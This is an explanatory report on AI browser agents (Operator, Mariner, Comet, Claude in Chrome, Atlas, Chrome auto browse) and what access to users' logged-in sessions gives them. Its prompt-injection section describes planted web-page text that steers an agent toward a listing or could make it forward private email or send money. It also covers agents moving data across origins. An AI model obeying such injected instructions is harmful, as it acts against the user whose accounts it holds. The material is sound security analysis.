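# The move of AI browser agents from remote browsers into users' own logged-in browsers

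## How a browser agent works and what a login gives it

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a user's task. Suppose a tenant asks one to find a landlord's email about a flat on Mill Road and book a viewing at one of the times given in the email. The booking form is on a public page, but the email is in the tenant's mailbox, which requires the tenant's login. To avoid the tenant's other appointments, the agent also needs the calendar, which is behind the same login.

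Vendors have put agents for this kind of work in different places. Operator, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing Operator* (2025), used a remote browser, which runs on the vendor's computers and has its own cookies, so the tenant would have had to sign in to the mailbox there. Atlas, announced nine months later in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), put the agent in the user's own browser, where the mailbox was probably already open. That saved the user a login and removed a barrier. How much of a barrier it was depends on mechanisms that are mostly older than the agents.

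### The loop

The language model inside a browser agent never handles the browser directly. It takes in text and images and produces text, and some of that text names an action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. A separate program, which developers call a harness, carries the action out. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, compares the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse. For the tenant's errand the cycle runs like this:

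1. The harness sends the model the tenant's request, together with a screenshot of the browser or the text of the open page.
2. The model works out what to do next and returns an action: click the mailbox's search field.
3. The harness performs the click in the browser.
4. The harness captures the page as it now looks and sends that back. The model picks its next action, which might be to type the street name.

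The cycle ends when the model returns a written answer or a question for the tenant instead of an action. *GapLeak* (2026), a paper on the privacy of web agents, finds the same cycle of observing, planning and acting in research prototypes and commercial products. The cycle is the same whether the agent launches its own browser, runs as an extension in the user's browser, or appears as a panel laid over the page.

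Agents differ in what they observe. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind Operator, which took in screenshots, reasoned over the current and earlier ones, and produced clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for connecting the company's Claude models to a browser, adds the page's accessibility tree, the outline of links, buttons and fields that browsers maintain for screen readers. The harness can send this tree with a reference number on each element, so the model can ask for a click on element 4 without finding the search button in a picture. Anthropic recommends trying the tree first because reading it often costs less than reading a screenshot and the reference numbers still work after small shifts in layout. Screenshots are still needed for things the tree leaves out, such as a map that the page draws as an image.

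A model can also return several actions in a single turn, such as clicking the field, typing the name and pressing Enter. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure. Because one batch can complete something consequential, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* tells developers who want a person to approve such actions to put the check before each action in the batch.

No step in the loop checks whose account is on the screen. If the browser is signed in to the tenant's mailbox, the next screenshot shows the mailbox, and any message the agent sends goes out under the tenant's name.

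### What the site remembers after a login

When the tenant signs in to webmail, the site requires a password and often a second factor, such as a code from a phone. To avoid repeating this for every page, the site then gives the browser a session cookie, a small file with an identifier that is hard to guess. The browser attaches the cookie to each later request to that site, and the site treats the request as the tenant's without requiring the password or second factor again. This signed-in state, called a live session, lasts until the cookie expires or somebody ends the session. The sample login cookie in Google's guide for web developers, *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, lasts 30 days (2,592,000 seconds).

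Thieves value session cookies because, as Google explains to developers, a cookie is normally a bearer token, so whoever holds it gets in with no further proof. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* points out that this theft bypasses two-factor authentication because it happens after login. Chrome now has a partial remedy, described in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026). On sites that adopt it, the browser keeps a private key in the computer's security chip, and the site issues short-lived cookies only to a browser that proves it has the key. A cookie that malware copies to another machine therefore soon stops working.

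Device binding does little to protect against a misled browser agent. An agent in the user's own browser doesn't need to copy or even see the cookie. When it requests the mailbox, the browser attaches the cookie as usual, on the right machine and with the right key. Device binding does make it harder to move an existing session from a laptop to a remote browser, which is another reason for the user to sign in again there.

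Keeping the password from the model has a similar limit. In ChatGPT's remote cloud browser, the user types the password into a secure form hidden from the model, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The agent then resumes the task in the signed-in session, where it no longer needs the password to read or send mail. Hiding the password is still worth doing because people reuse passwords and a password still works after a session ends.

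### Origins, and why an agent crosses them

A person may be signed in to a dozen sites in one browser while a page from an untrusted site is open in another tab. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter from a computer security textbook, gives the example of a malicious site open alongside Gmail. The same-origin policy stops the malicious page from reading the mail, because it generally bars code from one origin from reading or altering a page from another.

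An origin is the combination of a site's scheme, host name and port. The http and https versions of a site are therefore separate origins, even at the same host name, because their schemes differ. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* notes that there is no single policy, because the rules vary between browser features. The rules all aim to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on other sites. Chrome backs the policy with site isolation, which runs different sites in separate processes.

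The same-origin policy stops the page with the booking form from reading the tenant's mailbox, but the agent can read the landlord's message there, keep the times in its context and type one of them into the form. The policy doesn't block this because no code on either page accesses the other. The browser only displays one page and accepts typing on another, as it does when a person uses it.

Forbidding agents to work across sites would not help either, because a user's task can require it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, also warns that an attacker who gains control of an agent allowed to visit any site can effectively bypass site isolation, which in a local browser exposes the user's signed-in sites.

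In experiments, agents readily move data between origins. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) reports tests in which one page was embedded in a frame on another, using pages for email, insurance and airlines, among others. With every model and every pairing of pages, the agent read data from the framed page and wrote it into the other, a violation rate of 1.00. This suggests that the behavior is general to agents rather than a flaw in a particular model. The rate counts any movement of data between origins, whether or not it causes harm, and the tenant's own booking involves the same kind of movement.

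Several other browser protections depend on a person watching. Browsers display the site's address, ask before a site may use the camera, and block pop-up windows until the user has clicked something. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on securing these agents, observes that such checks presume a user who sees each page and performs each action. When an agent is at work, the click may come from the harness, and the user may not be watching.

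### Prompt injection

All this is tolerable while the agent does what the tenant wants. The main way for an outsider to change that is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against the user's wishes. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example. A user asks an AI to research apartments that meet certain criteria, but someone has planted text in one listing to persuade the AI that it must choose that listing, whatever the user's preferences. If this works, the user gets a poor recommendation and perhaps wastes an afternoon on a viewing.

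A person would see at once that such a sentence was part of the advertisement. A language model has a harder time because the vendor's instructions, the user's request, the web page and the model's own earlier reasoning all reach it as one continuous stream of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) explains that developers try to keep these apart with tags. The tags label each stretch of text by its role, such as the user's words or the output of a tool, which includes web pages. Models learn in training to give the roles different weight, but they learn this imperfectly. The paper cites earlier studies in which moving instructions from one role to another often left the model's output unchanged.

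Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and a careless program runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input separately so that the database engine never executes it. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent protection. He writes that a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, only "next token". He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. In his view, developers can make the trick harder and limit its consequences, but may never rule it out.

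Anthropic trains Claude to resist injected instructions and runs classifiers over what the browser returns, but it warns developers that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content that conflict with theirs. OpenAI says that only the user's direct instructions count as permission, and it offers developers wording to put in the agent's prompt. This rule is sensible, but the model receives it as text in the same stream as the page content.

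The damage a successful injection can do depends on what the agent can do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges that the Atlas agent can take many of the actions a user can, so the damage could in principle include forwarding private email or sending money. A sentence planted in a flat listing could make the agent forward email only if the browser is logged in to the user's mailbox.

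### Where the browser runs, and which sessions it holds

Device isolation keeps a browser agent away from the user's computer, files and everyday browser, and it depends on where the agent's browser runs. Account isolation keeps the agent away from accounts that the task does not need, and it depends on which live sessions the browser holds. People often conflate the two when they describe remote browsers as isolated and the user's own browser as exposed. Products exist with both kinds of isolation, with only one of them, and with neither.

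| | No live sessions to begin with | Live sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Remote browser | ChatGPT's cloud browser at launch | ChatGPT's cloud browser now, once the user has signed in |
| User's own browser | Atlas in logged-out mode (retired) | Claude in Chrome |

At launch, the cloud browser could open only public pages and stopped if a site required a login, according to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It could have filled in the tenant's booking form but could not have opened the webmail page to find the landlord's message. The current version can do both after the tenant signs in, though the browser still runs on OpenAI's computers and has no access to the tenant's tabs or saved passwords.

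OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode in which the agent ignored existing cookies and did not log in to any account without the user's specific approval. OpenAI has since retired Atlas, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes an extension that reads pages, clicks and types in the user's Chrome. 9to5Mac reports that the extension acts with the user's existing logins.

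Some products do not fit neatly into these rows. Atlas's agent worked in the user's everyday browser but could not open files or other applications on the computer, so it was still partly isolated from the device. The ChatGPT desktop app has a browser that runs on the user's machine but keeps its cookies separate from Chrome's. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* directs users to a Chrome extension when a task needs their existing sessions.

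Account isolation is also a matter of degree and has to be judged task by task. For the viewing, the agent needs the tenant's mailbox, so a session there doesn't breach isolation. But the agent needs only one message, and the session cookie gives it access to all of them. The session also outlasts the task. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, a login persists for future tasks until it expires or the user clears it. If the tenant next asks the agent to compare sofa prices, it still has access to a mailbox it doesn't need.

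## What the product documents show, from Operator to Chrome auto browse

Between October 2024 and January 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Perplexity all released browser agents, but they made different choices about where to run them, and not all of them moved from remote browsers to users' own. OpenAI's products roughly followed that path. Google's first agent ran in the user's Chrome and then moved to the cloud, and a successor in Chrome did not arrive until 2026. Perplexity put its agent in the user's browser from the start.

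The companies' launch posts and help pages are good evidence for dates, for who could use a product, and for features a user could find in a menu. They are weaker evidence that a company keeps its promises about what happens on its own computers, because users cannot check.

### Computer use and the first Project Mariner

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a feature that lets Claude look at screenshots, move a cursor, click and type. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) describes it as a public beta for developers, available through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Using only screenshots, Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of how well models use computers. Anthropic encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

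Anthropic didn't supply a browser either. Willison (2024) explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that the company didn't host a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one) for the model to work on. The developer had to provide the computer and send screenshots of it to the model.

Isolation was therefore up to the developer. In documentation from 2025, Anthropic recommends a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, and advises developers to keep account logins away from the model. Its sample set-up runs Firefox and a few office programs inside a container. Anthropic says developers who need a login can put the username and password in the prompt, inside a labelled tag, so the model reads the password as text. It warns that working in applications behind a login increases the risk from prompt injection.

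Following the advice isolated both the device and the accounts, but a developer could ignore it and connect Claude to a desktop with a signed-in browser.

Google's Project Mariner followed in December 2024 and started in the user's own browser. Pichai's *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, a post from Google's chief executive and the heads of its DeepMind laboratory, describes Mariner as an early research prototype that works through an experimental Chrome extension. An extension is a small program that a user adds to the browser. Only trusted testers had access to Mariner, and Google announced no price.

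The post doesn't discuss logins, but Mariner's design strongly suggests that it could use them. The extension clicks in the user's active tab, so it acts within whatever session is open there. If the tenant looking for the Mill Road flat had webmail open in that tab, Mariner would have had access to the tenant's mail. Google evidently expected something like this, since it said it was working on ways to counter attacks hidden in emails and documents.

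Google did confine Mariner in one respect, by letting it type, scroll and click only in the active tab. That made the agent easier to watch, but the user had to leave the tab to it while it worked.

### Operator and takeover mode

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. Pro cost $200 a month, according to the technology site AIChief. Operator used a remote browser that started without any of the user's logins. Users could give it several tasks by starting a separate conversation for each.

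Many of the errands that OpenAI advertised, such as restocking groceries on Instacart, normally need an account. OpenAI's way of getting a login into the remote browser was takeover mode. For the tenant's mailbox it would have worked like this:

1. The agent reaches the login page and stops. OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out automated visitors. The user can also take control at any other time.
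2. The tenant takes control of the remote browser and types the password into the site's login form. The tenant is at home but the browser isn't, so the password has to travel to OpenAI's computers before it reaches the site.
3. During the takeover, OpenAI says, Operator does not collect or take screenshots of what the user enters.
4. The tenant hands back control. The site has given the remote browser a session cookie by now, and the agent carries on in the signed-in mailbox.
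5. The session can then persist. If the tenant does nothing about it, a later task may start with the mailbox already open to the agent.

The evidence for these steps differs. The first depends on training, so the agent would usually stop at a login page but might not always. The third is a promise about OpenAI's own systems. Users could see that control had switched, but not what those systems recorded.

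The fifth step is a fairly safe inference. Operator's settings let users delete all browsing data and log out of every site with one click, an option that would have had little use if each task began in a clean browser. For ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator in July 2025, OpenAI advised users to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions. This also suggests that data carried over between tasks.

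The promise about screenshots covers only the takeover. Once the tenant handed back control, Operator would take screenshots of the inbox to read it. AIChief reports that OpenAI could keep Operator's chats and screenshots for up to 90 days after a user deleted them, compared with 30 days for ordinary ChatGPT data. Those records could include the landlord's email, though takeover mode kept the password out of them.

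Operator therefore started with both device isolation and account isolation, but each takeover reduced the account isolation. Operator never had access to the tenant's laptop. OpenAI treated the signed-in state as a reason for extra caution and required closer supervision on email and financial sites.

### Project Mariner goes to the cloud

Four months after Operator's launch, Google moved its own agent to the cloud, the opposite of what "the 2025 shift" suggests. At its I/O conference on 20 May 2025, it announced a version of Mariner that could do up to ten tasks at once in the background while the user did something else. ITdaily's *Google Rolls out Project Mariner* reports that this version ran on cloud virtual machines and no longer on the user's PC.

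Google's *How to use Project Mariner* limits access to adults in the United States who have a personal Google account and a Google AI Ultra subscription. The subscription cost $249.99 a month, according to Platformer's *At Google I/O, everything is changing and normal and scary and chill*.

The user now started a task on a Google web page and watched it through a live view. Google handled logins much as OpenAI did. When a site asked for a password or payment details, Mariner might pause and prompt the user to click "Take over". Google warned that its safety features might not always work as intended, and told users to supervise the agent closely on sites where they were logged in to sensitive accounts.

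Mariner also recorded its work so that users could replay it. The replay showed a blank screen while the user had taken over, but included everything else. Users could share a replay by link with anyone on the internet, and Google warned them to check it for private data first. If the tenant shared a replay of the viewing task, it could include the landlord's email.

Google clearly meant the cloud version to work in people's accounts. Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* describes the agent finding a furniture order in an email inbox and then looking for someone on Taskrabbit to assemble it. In another example, the agent finds a family recipe in Google Drive and orders the missing ingredients. The page doesn't explain how the agent got access to the inbox or Drive. Google's help page says users can add related tabs to a task but doesn't mention transferring cookies from their own browser,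 so takeover is the only documented way to give the agent access to their accounts.

The Chrome extension remained in a smaller role. A user could record a task in Chrome while explaining it aloud, and Mariner turned the recording into a list of steps. When the user launched the task, it ran on the virtual machines.

When Google introduced the cloud version of Mariner, it was still planning to bring agents to the user's own browser. In the same conference speech, *Google I/O 2025*, Pichai (2025) said that the company was starting to bring agentic capabilities to Chrome, Search and the Gemini app.

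### Comet and ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 Perplexity and OpenAI released agents with opposite designs eight days apart.

Perplexity's Comet is a complete browser built on Chromium, the open-source code beneath Chrome. According to Perplexity's help page, Gomez's *Getting Started with Comet*, users install it on a Windows or Mac computer and can import bookmarks, history and passwords from their previous browser. Comet asks for access to the computer's keychain, where the operating system keeps secrets, so that it can store website passwords, payment details and authentication tokens there. Perplexity says this information stays on the device in encrypted form.

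The help page gives no launch date or price. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that Perplexity announced Comet on 9 July 2025 for subscribers to its $200-a-month Max plan and a limited number of people from a waitlist. The *Comet* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, gives the same date.

Comet's agent worked in the browser on the user's own computer rather than in a remote one. Perplexity advertised it for "wrangling inboxes" and staying on top of finances, both of which normally need a login. The AI Agent Index, which records that advertising, also reports that Comet's requests appear to come from the user's home internet address, so to a webmail site the agent would have looked very much like the user. The index reports finding no documented sandboxing, meaning technical barriers around the agent.

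Perplexity gave Comet a limited release in July and a broad one in October for Mac and Windows, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025). PPC Land reports that the October release was free worldwide. The agent may not have been free, since the AI Agent Index lists a free tier, a $20 tier with access to the agentic mode, and a $200 tier with higher limits.

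OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) describes ChatGPT as working on "its own computer". According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), which covers the product's safety testing, the agent combined Operator's remote browser with an older research tool and a terminal for running code. It also kept Operator's takeover mode, so when a task needed a login, the agent paused and the user took control of the remote browser.

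This time OpenAI offered the agent on cheaper plans as well as its most expensive one. According to its release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), Pro, Plus and Team subscribers had access at launch, and Enterprise and Edu customers followed on 8 August. OpenAI planned to close the separate Operator site within weeks.

ChatGPT agent could also reach users' accounts through connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Google Drive and let the agent read data there without opening the site in a browser. One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a briefing on upcoming client meetings, starting from the user's calendar. In its discussion of prompt injection, the system card lists both connectors and sites where the user has logged the agent in as places from which an attacker might steal data.

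Both July products could work with a person's private accounts. Comet's access came with the browser, while users had to grant ChatGPT agent access one service at a time.

### Claude for Chrome and Atlas

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic followed Perplexity in offering a browser agent that runs on the user's own computer. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announces an extension for the user's existing Chrome browser, available to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. The plan cost $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). Anthropic later renamed the extension Claude in Chrome.

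Anthropic's Chrome agent needed no takeover mode for logging in, because it could use accounts, such as a mailbox, that the user was already signed in to. Anthropic's staff had used early versions to manage calendars, draft email replies and handle expense reports, all of which usually require an account. Users could grant or revoke access to particular sites. Anthropic still advised them to avoid sites with financial, legal or medical information, and it asked for testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive set-ups.

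This was a considerable change from computer use, which Anthropic had released to developers ten months earlier without a browser or sessions. In 2025 Anthropic was still advising developers in its documentation to keep logins away from the model, yet its new consumer tool came with whatever sessions the user's browser held. But Anthropic had no consumer product in a remote browser to move away from, because computer use had never been one.

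Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) record how the pilot expanded. It reached 10,000 Max users on 16 September and the rest of the Max waitlist on 29 September. All Max subscribers got access on 24 November, and subscribers to every paid plan on 18 December.

The extension also gained abilities that had once been a reason to run agents in the cloud. From 16 September it could keep working after the user switched tabs, as long as Chrome stayed open. By the end of that month it could work across several tabs, and Anthropic had improved its handling of Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack and other sites that people use while logged in. In November Anthropic added scheduled tasks. Google's first Mariner extension could act only in the active tab, and Google promoted background work as a benefit of moving Mariner to virtual machines. Anthropic provided some of the same benefit in the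 user's own browser, although the user's computer had to stay on.

OpenAI followed on 21 October 2025 with Atlas, a browser for the Mac. The company described Atlas's agent mode as a faster version of its July agent, built into the browser, so OpenAI now had the same agent in two places. The agent in Atlas used the logins in the user's own browser unless the user chose logged-out mode. OpenAI listed access to logged-in sites among the new risks.

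The browser was available worldwide, including to people on the free plan, but agent mode was a preview for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. As with Comet, counting the browser's users would therefore overstate how many had an agent in it.

Atlas and Comet were new browsers that had to acquire logged-in sessions, whereas the Claude extension inherited every live session in a browser the user may have had for years. OpenAI's *Setting up the Atlas browser* describes importing saved passwords and browsing history from Chrome, with permission to use the Mac's keychain, and Perplexity offered a similar import. If the import brought over no cookies, the tenant would still have had to sign in to webmail once in Atlas, with the browser filling in the saved password. After that, the difference disappears because the new browser holds the session as the old one did.

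### Google returns to Chrome

In January 2026 Google put an agent back in the user's browser. Google's *The new era of browsing* introduces Chrome auto browse for Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. The previous May, Google had listed Pro at $19.99 a month and Ultra at $249.99. Mariner had required Ultra, so a Google browser agent was now available on a much cheaper plan.

Google's testers used auto browse to collect tax documents, check whether bills were paid and manage subscriptions. They would already have been logged in to some of those sites in Chrome. For others, auto browse could sign in with passwords saved in Google Password Manager, if the user gave permission.

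In Operator's takeover mode, the user typed the password each time a site required one. With auto browse, the user could give the browser permission to sign in, so the agent could also reach accounts that were signed out when the task began. If the tenant's webmail session had expired overnight, auto browse might be able to start a new one.

Google ran auto browse alongside the cloud version of Mariner for a little over three months, then closed Mariner on 4 May 2026, just under a year after moving it to virtual machines. APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026) quotes the notice on Google's landing page that Mariner's technology had "voyaged to other Google products". Google had already moved staff off the project in March, according to Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026).

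There is little evidence that remote browsers were the reason for the closure. Google did not give that reason in its notice, and it directed people with complex tasks to another product, Gemini Agent, rather than to auto browse. Android Authority offers two explanations that have little to do with whose browser the agent uses: agents that work from screenshots need a lot of computing power, and interest had moved to tools that can also edit files and write code.

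### Who actually shifted

The table has two rows for Mariner because its two versions were so different. Prices are monthly.

| Product and date | Where the browser ran | Sessions at the start | How a login got in | First users and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, October 2024 | On a computer the developer provided | Up to the developer; Anthropic advised against sensitive logins | Password in the prompt, if the developer chose | Developers, at Anthropic's usage rates |
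| Project Mariner extension, December 2024 | User's Chrome | The user's, in the active tab | Usually there already | Trusted testers; no price announced |
| Operator, January 2025 | OpenAI's computers | None | Takeover mode | ChatGPT Pro in the US, $200 |
| Project Mariner in the cloud, May 2025 | Google's virtual machines | Not stated | "Take over" button | Google AI Ultra in the US, $249.99 |
| Comet, July 2025 | User's computer | Those the user had opened in Comet | Ordinary sign-in, helped by imported passwords | Perplexity Max, $200, and some of the waitlist |
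| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI's computers | None from the user's browser | Takeover mode; connectors for some services | ChatGPT Pro, Plus and Team |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | User's Chrome | The user's existing ones | Usually there already | 1,000 Claude Max users, $100 or $200 |
| Atlas, October 2025 | User's Mac | Those the user had opened in Atlas | Ordinary sign-in, helped by imported passwords | Agent mode for ChatGPT Plus, Pro and Business |
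| Chrome auto browse, January 2026 | User's Chrome | The user's existing ones | There already, or Google Password Manager with permission | Google AI Pro and Ultra in the US, from $19.99 at May 2025 prices |

If "the 2025 shift" means that companies moved their agents out of remote browsers that year, only OpenAI, of the four companies, comes close. Even OpenAI added an agent in users' own browsers without giving up its remote one. It still has the remote browser in 2026 but has retired Atlas. Google moved toward remote browsers in 2025 and returned to Chrome only after the year ended. Perplexity's first browser agent worked in a logged-in browser, as did Anthropic's first for consumers.

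The phrase works better as a description of what people could buy. In February 2025, the only agent the public could buy from these four companies was Operator, which cost $200 a month and used a remote browser. Google's extension was the only one of their agents that worked in a user's own browser, and it was limited to trusted testers. By the end of December, Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI all offered agents that worked through the user's own logins. Much of that change came from companies entering the market, so not all of it is evidence that vendors tried isolation and then changed their minds.

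The launch terms do not show that vendors consistently treated the logged-in designs as riskier. Comet and Operator both began on $200 plans, and the most expensive product in the table, the cloud version of Mariner, ran remotely. Anthropic was the most visibly cautious about letting an agent work in the user's own browser. It capped its pilot at 1,000 people and said it wanted stronger safeguards before a general release.

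OpenAI's launches ran in the opposite order. It limited Operator, the more isolated product, to its most expensive individual plan in one country, saying that it was starting small for safety. Nine months later, it launched the agent in Atlas to three subscription tiers worldwide, though only on Macs. OpenAI had learned from Operator and ChatGPT agent by then, so the wider launch doesn't necessarily mean it had become less careful. But most of that experience came from agents in remote browsers, which had no access to a user's existing logins.

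## What access to accounts added, from vendors' reasons and usage records

OpenAI and Anthropic both warned users about logged-in access when they launched agents with it, but presumably thought it was worth the risk. They gave different explanations of what it added. Perplexity later published records of what people asked its agent to do, and Amazon went to court to keep that agent out of its customers' accounts.

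### Reasons for using the user's own browser

When OpenAI announced Atlas, it argued mostly from the context available in the browser. It described the browser as "where all of your work, tools, and context come together" and said ChatGPT could help there without any copying and pasting. An optional feature, browser memories, let ChatGPT recall details from sites the user had visited. In OpenAI's example, a user asks ChatGPT to find the job postings they viewed the week before and summarize the trends in them.

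Neither request needs a login. Job postings and flat listings are usually public, and ChatGPT benefits from a record of which ones the user opened. A vendor could pass that record to an agent that has no access to the user's accounts. OpenAI treated context and logins as separable when it gave Atlas a logged-out mode.

Anthropic's reason depends directly on logins. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026), Anthropic points to everyday tools that have no connector to Claude, including vendor portals, internal dashboards and older systems. The extension can work in these through the browser, with the user's existing logins. If nobody has built a connector for a letting agency's old booking system, the login page may be the only means of access, and an agent in a signed-in browser can use the system as the staff do.

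Anthropic's argument is stronger than OpenAI's, because browsing history would not give an agent access to the dashboard. It applies less well to calendars, which ChatGPT agent could already read through a connector. Anthropic published this explanation the year after its pilot began, so it is better evidence of why the company kept the product than of why the company started it.

### Reasons for using a remote browser

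Google moved Project Mariner to the cloud so that people could keep using their browsers while it worked. Jaclyn Konzelmann, who oversaw Mariner at Google Labs, explained the change on Sequoia Capital's *Google I/O Afterparty*, a podcast recorded a week after the announcement. Testers of the Chrome extension enjoyed watching the agent click and type, but it took over their browser, and their feedback soon became "Can I please use my browser again?" On virtual machines, Mariner could do ten tasks at once in the background. Konzelmann recalled coming home from an errand, giving it three tasks and going back to the document she was writing.

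Operator had a similar advantage. Every's hands-on review *We Tried OpenAI's New Agent* (2025) notes that people could use it from any device, including a phone, because the browser was in an OpenAI data center. For the same reason, a remote browser should be able to keep working after the user closes their laptop, which an agent in the user's own browser can't do.

Mariner lost some of the context it had in the user's browser when it moved to the cloud, and Google tried to restore it with a companion extension that could see the user's open tabs. If the user had a chicken recipe open, they could tell Mariner to order the ingredients, and it would open the recipe page again on its virtual machine. This works for a public recipe, but if the tenant's webmail were open, the virtual machine would probably reach a login page, because the tab's address doesn't include the session.

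Konzelmann also described a possible compromise, an agent that runs in the background on the user's own device. Anthropic's extension could do this by September 2025. After that, background work was a weaker reason to choose a remote browser, though users still had reason to choose one for running many tasks at once or working from a phone.

### The practical limits of remote browsers

Operator began without any of the user's logged-in sessions, so in a task that involved three accounts, the user might have to take over three times to log in, and again for any CAPTCHAs. Each interruption reduced the benefit of having Operator work in the background. OpenAI also required the user to watch while Operator worked on email sites. The tenant could have left Operator alone to search public listings, but would have had to watch it look for the landlord's message. Operator declined some other account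 tasks, including banking transactions.

Every's reviewer found that Reddit and many other sites already blocked AI agents. Sites can recognize a remote browser by its internet address, which belongs to a data center rather than a home or office. An agent in the user's own browser, such as Comet's, is harder to detect because it shares the user's address.

According to Every, OpenAI itself also kept Operator off some sites owned by competitors and off resource-intensive ones such as the design tool Figma. Avoiding resource-intensive sites makes sense when OpenAI has to supply the computer as well as the model. In a user's own browser, the user's machine runs the site.

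Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* called Operator "promising but frustrating". A few trials that OpenAI published, with ten attempts at each task, suggest that missing logins were only part of the problem. Operator succeeded every time at creating a shopping list in Todoist and building a playlist in Spotify, two tasks that normally require an account. It succeeded only three times in ten at finding a suitable townhouse on Redfin, a property site that anyone can search. It also succeeded three times in ten at finding a concert hall on a venue site, but eight times in ten when the prompt gave exact hours and hints about the filters.

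Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, and the tasks differed in other ways besides whether they needed an account. Still, the trials suggest that Operator could work well in an account once someone had signed it in. The lack of logged-in sessions mainly took up users' time and attention.

### What people asked Comet's agent to do

The largest published record of how people used one of these agents comes from Perplexity. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied Comet on desktop computers from its launch on 9 July 2025 to 22 October. They took overall figures from millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries. To see what people wanted from the agent, they classified every agentic query from a random sample of 100,000 agent users.

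A query counted as agentic if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email client, through a connector. An ordinary web search did not count. A classifier then sorted each query by topic and task. Its labels matched those in a reference set of 1,000 queries 89% of the time for topics and 81% for tasks.

Productivity was the largest topic, with 36% of agentic queries, followed by learning with 21%, media with 16% and shopping with 10%. The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9%. About 55% of queries were for personal purposes and 30% for work.

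The paper's main results list every site with more than 1% of the queries, but they don't give the share of tasks that needed an account. The table groups those sites by whether they generally require a login, but this grouping is an estimate, not a finding of the study.

| Sites | Share of agentic queries | Need for an account |
|---|---|---|
| Email and messaging services | 13.7% | Almost always |
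| Google Docs, Sheets, Slides and Forms; LinkedIn | 21.4% | Usually |
| Instagram, X, Facebook, Coursera, NetAcad, Canvas, Canva, Notion | 14.2% | Depends on the task |
| YouTube, Amazon, Google Maps, GitHub | 14.5% | Often unnecessary for searching and reading |
| All other sites | 36.2% | Unknown |

On this estimate, at least about a seventh of the queries to Comet's agent needed an account, and probably over a third did. The agent may have reached some of those accounts through connectors, so the figures don't show how often it relied on a live session in the browser.

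Comet's users asked for help choosing products more often than help buying them, though vendors often advertised agents that fill a cart and check out. Searching for products appeared in 6.4% of queries and summarizing product information in 5.2%, and a person can usually do both while signed out. Buying goods was not among the ten most common tasks, so it appeared in fewer than 3.3% of queries.

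The sample leans toward enthusiasts. People who had access from the first day were 4.3% of users but made 18.9% of agentic queries. The study excludes enterprise customers, the people most likely to have the internal dashboards and vendor portals that Anthropic described. It also excludes incognito queries and users who had opted out of letting Perplexity keep their data for training, so the most privacy-minded use is missing.

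Five of the six authors worked at Perplexity, which had an interest in showing that people found its agent useful. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* raises the same concern about a June 2026 follow-up by four of the same authors, which found that a newer, paid Perplexity agent outperformed an older, free assistant. The December figures are less vulnerable to this concern because they only count requests. But they don't show how many requests succeeded, or whether people would have asked an agent in a remote browser for the same things.

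### Why benchmark scores don't measure the value of a login

Benchmarks measure success on tasks for which the user's own logins make little difference. When OpenAI launched Operator, it reported that the underlying model scored 87% on WebVoyager and 58.1% on WebArena. WebVoyager tests agents on live sites such as Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps. In one sample task that OpenAI shows, the agent must finish a grammar quiz on the Cambridge Dictionary site "without login", so access to the user's logged-in session would add nothing.

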